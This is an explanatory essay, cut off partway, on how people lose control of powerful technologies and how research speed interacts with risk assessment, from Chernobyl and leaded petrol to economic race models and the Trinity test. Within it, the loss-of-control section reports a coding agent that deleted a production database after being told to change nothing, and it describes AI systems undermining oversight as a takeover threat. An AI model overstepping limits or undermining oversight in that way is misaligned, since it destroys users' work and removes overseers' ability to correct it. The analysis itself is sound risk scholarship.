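# Losing control of powerful technologies when research outruns risk assessment

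## What it means to lose control of a technology

People lose control of a technology when those responsible for it can no longer stop, contain or reverse its harmful effects. Most inventions never come near that point. A manufacturer can recall a car with bad brakes, and a regulator can take a drug off the market. Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) are exceptions, because one mistake with them could do irreversible damage.

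Scientists and governments have argued since the 1940s about how fast to develop powerful technologies and how much to find out first. One position is that research acceleration makes loss of control more likely when nobody has first assessed the risks systematically. Research acceleration is a rise in the rate at which a field produces new capabilities, whether from money, competition or automation. There are serious arguments against this position, starting with the fact that delay has dangers too.

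### Three ways to lose control

A physical process can run away faster than its operators can act. In the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine, steam absorbed fewer neutrons than the cooling water it replaced, so at low power extra steam increased fission, which produced more heat and more steam. During an electrical test on 26 April 1986, the operators withdrew nearly all the control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. Lowering them again would have taken about 20 seconds, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*. But the power surged to an estimated 100 times the reactor's rated output, and explosions destroyed the core within a few seconds.

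Other things can't be recalled once they spread. In 1956 the geneticist Warwick Kerr brought African honeybee queens to a research station in the Brazilian state of São Paulo, hoping to breed a bee that would make more honey in the tropics. In October 1957 a local beekeeper removed the screens that kept the queens in their hives, and 26 queens escaped with small swarms, as *Engaging indigenous and academic knowledge on bees in the Amazon* recounts. Their hybrid descendants now range from northern Argentina to the central and southern United States, according to *Reexamination of honey bee Africanization in Mexico*. Published knowledge is just as hard to recall, and so are the weights of an AI model, the numerical parameters that make it work. A hosting site can delete weights that a developer has released, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*,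 point out that this doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

Control can also be lost more slowly, as a technology becomes entrenched. In the early 1920s General Motors wanted an additive to stop its new engine from knocking, and it chose tetraethyl lead although an alcohol additive worked equally well. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee's history for the European Environment Agency, quotes the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson, who warned in 1925 that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government recognized the danger. He was right, and the United States and Europe began to phase it out only in the 1970s and 1980s. A ban was still physically possible in 1950, but an industry had grown up around the additive, and for decades that industry and the researchers it paid were the main source of information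 about its effects.

These differences determine when an assessment can still help. It has to come before anyone starts a reaction that could run away, or releases an organism or a set of model weights. Entrenchment leaves more time, but it gets harder to reverse every year. It is also only a partial loss of control, since nearly every country had stopped using leaded petrol by 2012, though much of the lead is still in the soil.

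### How severe and how lasting

In a review for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that "loss of control" has no common meaning across safety-critical industries outside AI. In aviation it can refer to an aircraft that leaves its intended flight path or to a remote pilot who cannot command a drone. In nuclear power it covers both a chain reaction that ends in an explosion and a lost radioactive source. US defence documents apply it to an enemy who seizes a weapon, to stolen information and to near-misses in air combat.

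AI policy also lacks a single definition of losing control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The first *International AI Safety Report*, from 2025, required "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that wiped a production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This arguably counts as loss of control under the European wording but clearly does not under the report's. They also asked whether the 2025 wording covered cases where people could regain control, but only at enormous cost. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues include such cases. They also distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from a passive kind, close to entrenchment, in which people gradually lose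 control by relying too heavily on AI.

To find out what AI researchers have in mind when they use the phrase, Stix and colleagues went through 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 gave enough detail for anyone to estimate the economic damage. The authors placed these on two axes. Severity means how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence means how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way. From this they derived three degrees:

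| Degree | What happens | Where the boundary lies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion in losses | An AI agent makes a purchase when its user asked only for the cheapest option |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage; containment is possible but difficult and perhaps very costly | Between the other two | An AI system escalates a military conflict into mutual bombing |
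| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm | Existential catastrophe | Human extinction |

The $1.4 billion figure is a threshold for events of national importance that the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies set in 2011, adjusted for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded, four were strict, and none was a mere deviation, so the paper keeps the term "loss of control" for the upper two degrees. That seems right, because if an engineer can restore the deleted database from a backup that afternoon, something has failed but the people responsible are still in charge.

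The chart behind the taxonomy is weaker than the vocabulary. It uses the same estimate of economic damage on both axes because separate data were lacking, so it cannot show an event that is severe but brief, or mild but permanent. The escaped bees are closer to the second kind. A chart would also miss what the paper calls a "creeping problem", a loss of control that nobody can date. Leaded petrol is an example, whereas investigators can date the Chernobyl explosions to the minute.

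### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a general difficulty known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

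People learn about a technology's effects late because many of them depend on how it is used once it is widespread. Control weakens because users, firms and officials acquire an interest in keeping things as they are. Collingridge saw further obstacles, which Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected. Competition between firms or states narrows the options considered, and experts grow dogmatic about the technology they have backed. Large scale worsens these problems, since a project with long lead times, huge units and specialised infrastructure is slow to correct if it proves to be a mistake.

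*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) stresses that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable. He advised keeping alternatives open, preferring choices that are easy to reverse, and moving in small steps so that people can learn from errors. This advice works well for power stations and petrol, but it is harder to apply to anything that can escape control or spread too far to be recalled, because people may not survive the first error. Collingridge also held that societies should avoid decisions they cannot take incrementally, and a strict reading of that rule would exclude some of the technologies at issue altogether.

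Edward Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that experience refutes the dilemma in its extreme form. New technologies often do harm by familiar mechanisms, such as pollution by substances whose behaviour chemists already understand, so regulators need not wait for decades of use. In other cases, such as risks from scientific research itself, knowledge is poor but control is strong. Public funders can attach conditions, and the researchers form a small community that can argue things out or accept a moratorium, an agreed or imposed halt to a kind of research. The hard cases are newly discovered mechanisms of harm, dangers that depend on how people respond to a new capability, and technologies so diffuse that a single name covers many different activities. Parson puts AI in this last group.

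Leaded petrol is an imperfect example of the dilemma. Physicians had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and in 1925 Henderson publicly described how leaded petrol would cause harm. But no independent study had measured the size of the danger, and nobody had both the power and the will to wait for one.

### Why speed matters

People may have a period of both knowledge and control after they understand a technology's risks and before changing it becomes too costly. Acceleration shortens this period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology becomes entrenched ten years after its invention and that its risks take six years to understand, which leaves society four years to act. Two of the six years are laboratory work, which speeds up when the whole field speeds up. The other four are spent waiting for slow harms to appear, and acceleration doesn't shorten that wait.

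If the field moves twice as fast, the technology becomes entrenched after five years instead of ten. The laboratory work takes one year instead of two, but the waiting still takes four, so understanding also arrives after five years, leaving no time to act. Even if every part of the assessment took half as long, the period for acting would shrink from four years to two, and a parliament would not legislate twice as fast to compensate. Legal scholars call the law's failure to keep up the pacing problem, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats it as compounding the Collingridge dilemma. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) suggests that the dilemma is perhaps most apparent in AI, where developers often cannot forecast risks until they have deployed a system at scale.

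The arithmetic rests on an assumption, namely that part of the assessment runs on calendar time. If faster research also produced much better tests or better means of containment, the period could grow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the comparison as a gap,

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where the first term stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t and the second for people's capacity to govern them. The gap widens whenever the first grows faster than the second. A widening gap does not by itself establish that control is inadequate, as the same paper makes clear, because control may have started with plenty to spare. Nor does anyone have a unit in which to measure either term. So evidence that a field is moving fast is not yet evidence that it is out of hand.

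Governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm, but acting early may lock in measures that do not work. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

### Assessment before use

In technology assessment, analysts study the likely effects of a new technology, ideally before it is in wide use, and report to the people who must decide about it. The practice took shape in the United States in the 1960s, with studies of technologies such as supersonic transport, and several European parliaments now have offices for it. Environmental impact assessment is a closely related practice.

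Both have a disappointing record. Parson finds that they have rarely informed decisions about risk in advance, and that they have drifted towards easier questions or turned into largely procedural requirements. The main reason Parson gives is that an innovation's benefits are usually concrete, immediate and go to somebody in particular, whereas its harms are diffuse, delayed and shared. Officials seldom know the harms with confidence when they have to decide. They can still check whether a report has been filed, which helps explain why the requirements become procedural.

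A report may also be weak evidence of safety. General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to test leaded petrol on animals, and the agreement let the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, comment on drafts and approve them before publication. The bureau found no risk to the public. Needleman and Gee report that critics, including the Surgeon General, objected that it had used too few animals and exposed them for too short a time. The companies had already been producing the additive for some time.

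The bureau's study was, at least in form, a risk assessment, a structured account of what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. A pre-deployment assessment is one that the developer must complete before anyone, including its own staff, uses the technology. Internal use is included because a reactor test or a laboratory culture can cause harm without ever reaching a customer. A gate is a point at which work may not continue until somebody with the authority to refuse has accepted the assessment. Often the gate depends on a risk threshold, a level of risk or capability fixed in advance that triggers a safeguard or a halt. The developer may also have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

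The risks of leaded petrol were assessed, but there was no effective checkpoint at which it could be stopped. The Chernobyl test had neither a useful risk assessment nor an effective checkpoint. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, the staff saw the test as a matter for the non-nuclear part of the plant, and the team running it did not coordinate properly with the people responsible for the reactor's safety.

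### What would count against the claim

The claim that accelerating research without assessing its risks makes loss of control more likely rests on two points, one about speed and one about assessment, and either could be wrong. The point about speed would be weaker if slower research left people exposed to some existing danger for longer. Such exposure is a state risk, which builds up for as long as a dangerous situation lasts, unlike a step risk, which people incur once when they create or use a new capability. The point about assessment would be weaker if assessments seldom changed what anyone did, if they regularly missed the failure that later occurred, or if fields that skipped assessment had kept control by other means, such as small experiments and quick corrections.

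Seven cases bear on these questions: the first atomic bomb test, together with later particle colliders; recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms; nuclear power plants; experiments that make pathogens more dangerous; mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes whose molecules mirror those of natural life; AI companies whose systems speed up their own development; and the laws and bills that would require assessment of AI before use. Each case concerns a fast-moving technology with large destructive potential, and each raises the question of whether the risks were assessed in time, too late or not at all.

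Cases chosen for their danger can show how people kept or lost control of a technology, but not how often. A good outcome is also weak evidence of control when the feared event was improbable. Parson allows that the recombinant DNA and collider decisions may have been either responsible risk management or a ritual followed by good luck. The outcome alone cannot show which, so it is more useful to examine what the assessors knew at the time, how they reasoned, and whether an unfavourable answer would have stopped the work.

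## Does faster research raise the risk? The models and the counterarguments

Economists and philosophers have built simple mathematical models of how research speed affects the risk of catastrophe. The models can't predict the odds of a disaster, but they show which assumptions make faster research dangerous or safe.

### Step risk and state risk

Many of the models rest on the distinction between state risk, which builds up over time, and step risk, which people take once. The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have introduced the distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Asteroids pose a state risk, as *State vs. step risk* explains, because if nobody can deflect them, one of a certain size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. The first run of a new kind of reactor poses a step risk, and it is about as dangerous next year as this year unless somebody uses the year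 to prepare.

Suppose that a technology takes ten research steps, each with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. A safety review cuts that chance to 0.4%, but it takes six months, and the reviewers can do only one at a time. If researchers take a step every twelve months, the reviewers can check all ten, and the total risk is 1 − 0.996^10, or about 3.9%. If researchers take a step every two months, the reviewers can check only a third of them. The average risk per step is then 1.467%, and the total is about 13.7%. In this example, speed raises the risk only because the reviewers can't keep up.

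The finished technology may also end an existing danger, such as a class of pandemics that a new vaccine would prevent. The slow programme leaves people exposed to that danger for ten years and the fast one for 20 months.

| Background danger | Total risk, one step every 12 months | Total risk, one step every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| 0.5% a year | 8.6% | 14.5% |
| 2% a year | 21.5% | 16.6% |

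The slow programme is safer if the background danger is below about 1.3% a year, and the fast one is safer if it is above that. Much of the disagreement about speed is about how large this danger is and what counts as part of it.

### Waiting to learn

Delay can also be valuable because people learn in the meantime. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974 about projects that permanently alter a natural area. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project has an 80% chance of bringing 10 units of benefit and a 20% chance of doing 30 units of harm. Its expected value is 8 − 6 = 2, so a planner who must decide today should go ahead. But suppose a year of study would show whether the project is harmful, and waiting would reduce the benefit from 10 units to 9. A planner who waits, and then builds only if the project is safe, can expect 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. The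 difference of 5.2 is the option value of waiting.

The advantage of waiting disappears if the harm is easy to reverse. If the planner could start now and stop after only 3 units of harm, starting now would be worth 8 − 0.6 = 7.4, slightly more than waiting. The advantage also disappears if the year brings no new information, since the delay then only postpones the benefit.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied similar reasoning to technologies like generative AI that could spread through the whole economy. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology turns out to have disastrous uses with probability μ. If it does, the disaster arrives at random at a rate λ, and each sector that has switched is unable to switch back with probability η.

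No news is good news here, because every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. The paper's numerical example starts with μ at 20% and an average wait of 20 years for a disaster, if there is to be one. After 20 quiet years μ is down to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. The planner should switch a sector to the new technology once

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη [ Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N) ].

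Q_O and Q_N are the quality of the old and new technologies, and g_O and g_N are their growth rates. α is the new technology's suitability for the sector, δ is the damage it does after a disaster, and ρ is the planner's discount rate. The left side is the extra output from switching now. The right side is the chance that a disaster strikes now and traps the sector, multiplied by everything the sector would then lose.

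In this model, a technology that improves faster should often be adopted more slowly, because the damage grows along with the technology's abilities. With a discount rate of 4%, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71 times the first year's loss, and one that grows by 3.8% a year has a present value of 500 times. The benefits of a safe technology grow too, but a short delay takes little away from them. In the paper's example, the best path reaches full adoption after about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one.

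This result holds only when damages are large. If the damage in a sector is smaller than its output, faster growth is a reason for faster adoption. A more important limit for the debate about research is that the model covers only the use of a technology. In the model, adoption affects neither how fast the technology improves nor how fast society learns about the danger. The model therefore supports holding back dangerous uses until people know more, but offers little guidance on whether laboratories should slow down.

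Acemoglu and Lensman also explain why private firms adopt too early. A firm makes the same calculation as the planner but counts only the damage it suffers itself. Firms may even adopt the technology in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so one of the most harmful uses might come first. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but setting it requires detailed knowledge of the damages. A cruder remedy is to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a disaster looks unlikely enough.

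Many dangers, however, become apparent only when people use a technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning by doing, through scaling a technology up, and learning by waiting. In the model, scaling up is irreversible and waiting delays the benefits. The developer may know more than the regulator, and it is more eager to proceed than is best for society because it bears less of the harm or takes more of the gain.

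Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how far the developer may scale up in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in, setting it at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. A developer may stay below the cap because it sees some reason to wait for more information. Because the developer is keener than society to scale up, any reason that justifies waiting from its point of view also justifies waiting from society's. They also show that, among the policies with this worst-case guarantee, the speed limit is the only one that the regulator never has reason to abandon later.

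### Races and lone actors

Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator deals with a single developer, and its cap holds. When several developers compete, each may take risks that all of them would rather avoid. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ (a different μ from the one above), and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

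Suppose that no team knows how capable anybody is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and beating a rival to success is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous by ε. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ is as large as en or larger, the teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

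| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely at these settings. Surprisingly, disaster is least likely when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a stronger reason to cut corners. This counts against asking competitors to disclose their progress, although the paper also points out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that would reduce enmity.

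The model does not represent time. Racing is dangerous in it only because teams gain ground by skimping on precautions, and when skill matters much more than skimping, they can race safely. The model also leaves out any authority that could enforce a minimum level of safety on all the teams. Such enforcement is the obvious remedy, but it is hard to arrange between hostile states.

Having many developers can be a problem even when they aren't competing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered people who all care about the common good and can each launch a project alone. If everyone follows their own judgement, the project goes ahead too often, because the most optimistic person decides for everybody. Suppose a project is harmful and each of ten laboratories has an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking it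 worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With 20 laboratories it is about 64%. Faster research can increase the number of laboratories able to go ahead, since more people can develop a technology as it gets cheaper and easier.

The formula assumes that the laboratories make their mistakes independently. Researchers who read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the figure. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that past experience does not support their remedy, the principle of conformity in their paper's title. Vetoes can also stop safe projects. If any one of ten reviewers can block a project, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly condemning a safe one, they will block about 40% of safe projects.

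Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, found that a tax on expected harm cannot bring about the best outcome when developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe their beliefs. In their alternative, the regulator either allows immediate release or requires a period of controlled testing. If it requires testing, it uses the results to decide whether to release the algorithm to the public or withdraw it.

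### The case for speed

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that people who care about the survival of civilisation should usually want technology to advance faster. Their simplest model makes the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe, δ, depend only on the level of technology, A. To find the total risk X, they add up the danger at every level of technology that civilisation passes through:

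X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA,

where Ȧ is the speed of progress. The probability of surviving indefinitely is e^(−X). Faster progress makes X smaller because people spend less time at each dangerous level. If the danger never fades, X may be infinite, in which case catastrophe is certain and extra speed cannot make it any more so. Stopping is the worst choice in this model, since people would then face the same yearly danger for ever.

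The simplest model gives no reason for the danger to fade. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer one, which is that safety is a luxury. As people grow richer, additional consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a sensible government spends more on safety. The yearly risk rises and then falls, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), describing an earlier version of the theory, explains that growth may make each year more dangerous for a while but leave fewer dangerous years.

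In their own simulation, civilisation has about a 65% chance of long-term survival from today, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology adds only about 0.7 percentage points. The leap would do more harm than good if it carried more than about a 1.1% chance of catastrophe, and a single unreviewed step in the invented example is riskier than that.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results also depend on safety keeping pace with technology. In their counterexample, the yearly risk is A multiplied by x, where A is the level of technology and x shrinks as (1 + t)^(−2) because protective policies and tools improve on a fixed timetable. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, total risk is finite and people may survive. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, total risk is infinite and a catastrophe is certain. The same danger arises when risk assessment takes a set number of years however fast research moves, as when doctors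 needed years to see the slow effects of leaded petrol.

They call step risk "transition risk" and make its yearly hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, each new technology is equally risky however quickly it follows the last, so speed does not affect the total risk. Going faster lowers the total if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. In the invented example, going six times as fast makes the yearly risk 22 times as high, so ζ is about 1.7.

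Under optimal policy, faster progress prompts more spending on safety, so acceleration can lower total risk even when ζ is somewhat above 1. But in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula, a safety measure protects against any number of experiments at once. They consider this assumption reasonable for monitoring wastewater to catch pandemics early, but unreasonable for safety equipment that every laboratory needs. Expert reviews are more like the equipment, since a reviewer who is busy with one experiment can't examine another.

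In the revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically positive and may easily be high. Some readers have drawn stronger conclusions than the argument supports. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post about the revision, concludes that risk "is outrun", though it also quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's concession that faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The 2024 version says explicitly that it is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, and it counts the earlier arrival of strict regulation among the benefits of growth.

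The weakest assumption is that governments will act sensibly. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) accepts the Kuznets curve only if nothing, such as a lack of coordination, prevents societies from spending more on safety. In a 2019 discussion of the earlier growth model, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of being conquered can lead countries to build dangerous technologies however rich they are. The race model describes this kind of failure. Trammell and Aschenbrenner recognise that bad policy could overturn their conclusion, but they think it would have to be bad enough, for long enough, to outweigh a potentially large benefit. Nuclear-armed states have been rivals since the 1940s, so a lasting failure of that kind is plausible.

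Jones (2024), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks when the prosperity from rapid AI progress would justify a risk of extinction and when society should stop. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Take a person who consumes five times the level C = 1 at which life is no better than death, and who is offered ten times their current consumption. If the value of consumption is its logarithm, the offer justifies up to a 59% risk of death. If the value is 1 − 1/C, which can never exceed 1, the offer justifies only 18%, and no increase in consumption would justify more than 20%. So two economists who agree about AI's dangers and its effect on growth can still recommend opposite policies because they value extra consumption differently.

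Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that Jones's planner accepts far more risk when AI can reduce mortality as well as raise incomes. Bostrom's own argument starts from the lives that could be lost to delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence, by which he means AI able to speed up medicine enormously, might prevent most of those deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

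In his simplest calculation, Bostrom assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. The second figure is the life expectancy of someone who kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence now has probability x of killing everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97%. Even at a 96% risk of killing everyone, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56. Bostrom uses the result only as a first step, and he observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once.

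The 97% figure is sensitive to its assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same formula would put the limit at 33%. If people discounted future years at 3% a year, a rate Bostrom uses later in the paper, the limit would be about 44% even with a life expectancy of 1,400 years. These are still high risks, and they don't refute the basic point that delay leads to deaths.

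When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, launching immediately is no longer always best. The longest delays are best when safety improves at a moderate rate, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it useless. He expects progress to be fastest just after developers have a system capable of general intelligence, when they can study the system itself. For many of the parameter values he considers, the best plan is therefore to reach that capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

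One version of the model adds safety tests. A system that would cause a catastrophe with probability r fails each test with probability r, and the developer tests again whenever further work has cut the risk by another 20%. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Bostrom stresses that testing is valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

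Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. In the introduction to his online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he originally planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, but left it for future work. The omission matters because the choice of aim can change which speed of research looks safer. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years implies a death rate of about 2.5% a year, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's risk of existential catastrophe at 0.1% a year. In the invented example, the fast programme is safer than the slow one when the background danger exceeds 1.3% a year. So someone who counted ordinary deaths as part of that danger, and expected the technology to end them, would choose the fast programme, while someone who agreed on every fact but counted only the end of civilisation would choose the slow one.

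This also helps to explain why Bostrom's earlier work pointed to the opposite conclusion. In *Superintelligence* he judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself, so he considered fast progress in computer hardware broadly undesirable, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of the book. The same discussion notes that concern for people now alive favours speed. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs background danger against the danger of AI for humanity as a whole, and finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational. It adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept more, so a company's leaders could act rationally and still take a bigger risk than humanity should.

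### Changing the order instead of the speed

In the argument for faster growth, technology is a single quantity, but governments and funders can speed up some research and slow the rest. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce the danger of pandemics more than speeding up or slowing all research. Bostrom proposed this approach in 2002 and called it differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first.

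In the invented example, suppose researchers first worked on improving the review process and cut the time for each review from six months to two. Reviewers could then keep up with a step every two months, and the fast programme's risk, excluding background danger, would fall from 13.7% to 3.9%.

Critics object that nobody can sort technologies into helpful and harmful ones in advance. Fritz Haber's process for making ammonia made fertiliser cheap and also supplied Germany with explosives during the First World War. Training methods that make an AI model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell, and the extra revenue may pay for more powerful models. A government that misjudged a technology might delay a vaccine or subsidise a weapon.

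The objection is strongest against attempts to slow whole fields of basic science, whose uses nobody can foresee, and weaker against attempts to speed up work such as wastewater monitoring or better laboratory containment, which is hard to turn into weapons. Regulators can also sort uses by risk more easily than they can sort discoveries. A regulator that follows Acemoglu and Lensman's advice needs only a rough idea of which sectors could do the most harm.

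The two halves of the policy also require different amounts of cooperation. Slowing a dangerous technology works only if nearly everyone who could develop it holds back, and in the unilateralist's curse model a single exception is enough to defeat the effort. But one foundation or government can pay for a better detector on its own. If ten potential funders each have a modest chance of doing so, at least one probably will.

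### When each side is right

The best pace in the invented example is one step every six months, which falls between the slow programme's one step a year and the fast programme's one every two months. It is the fastest pace at which the reviewers can still check everything. The work then takes five years, and with a background danger of 2% a year the total risk is about 13.2%, compared with 21.5% for the slow programme and 16.6% for the fast one. Going any slower prolongs exposure to the background danger without making any step safer. Skipping reviews to go at the fast pace would reduce the total risk only if the background danger were above about 3.2% a year, which is higher than the ordinary death rate in Bostrom's calculation.

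The advocates of speed are therefore right when a serious danger already exists, the new technology would remove it, and safety work can keep up. All three conditions matter because a faster route to a better weapon doesn't shorten anyone's exposure to disease, and an early vaccine saves fewer lives if its makers rushed the trials that would have revealed a fault. Speed is also better when mistakes are small and reversible, because people then learn more from trying a technology than from waiting.

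Slowing down is right when a mistake would be irreversible and more time would produce knowledge or protection that money alone cannot buy sooner. The slowdown must also bind the people most likely to take risks. If only the careful teams hold back, a careless one is more likely to win, a problem that also affects the 2026 proposals to slow AI. Someone must also use the extra time, because a pause in which nobody tests or builds anything adds to state risk and leaves the next step as dangerous as before.

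The result depends heavily on how much of the danger a review removes, and the invented example assumes four-fifths. If reviewers caught nothing, each step would still carry a 2% risk, and ten steps would carry a total risk of 18.3% at any speed. The slow programme's extra years would then only add to the background danger.

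## Atomic bombs and particle colliders: calculating whether a test could destroy the planet

Engineers usually learn how a new technology fails from small failures. In the 1940s, and again around 2000, physicists had to decide whether a single experiment might end all life on Earth. They couldn't use a trial run to find out, so they had to rely on calculation. These cases show how far people can trust such calculations.

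### Teller's question

In the summer of 1942, a few physicists met at Berkeley, California, under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. According to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, they were discussing a fusion bomb, in which the heat of an exploding fission bomb makes light atomic nuclei join together and release far more energy. Edward Teller, one of the group, wondered whether the same heat could start fusion in the air, which is mostly nitrogen. If nitrogen nuclei collided hard enough to react, the energy released would heat the nitrogen around them, and the reaction might spread until it burned the whole atmosphere. Hydrogen in the oceans might burn in the same way.

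Oppenheimer took a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton, and they discussed the risk to the atmosphere at Compton's holiday home on a lake in Michigan. The two men concluded that only further experiments could confirm the air was safe, Wiescher and Langanke (2024) write in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, citing Compton's memoir.

Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion in stars, had worked through the problem. Nitrogen nuclei carry a strong positive charge and repel one another, so they react only if they collide at enormous speed. Bethe found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he put it in a 1991 interview included in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023). He also found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed with him.

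The weak point was the data. When the first atomic bomb exploded in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Just before the test, the physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe told Horgan that the idea never crossed his mind that morning, and that he worried only that the bomb would be a dud. But James Conant, one of the project's overseers, saw the flash last longer than he expected, and his first thought was that the air had ignited.

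### The energy budget in LA-602

The surviving account of the calculation is LA-602, a Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller from August 1946, 13 months after Trinity. Some later accounts, including *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014), treat it as the document that cleared the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an unpublished report in 1943, so the physicists probably had some version of the argument before the test, but we can't tell from LA-602 how thorough that version was.

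According to "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", a fire in the air can spread only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. The nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, and the hot electrons give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The paper's safety factor is the energy loss divided by the gain. If it is above 1, the fire goes out.

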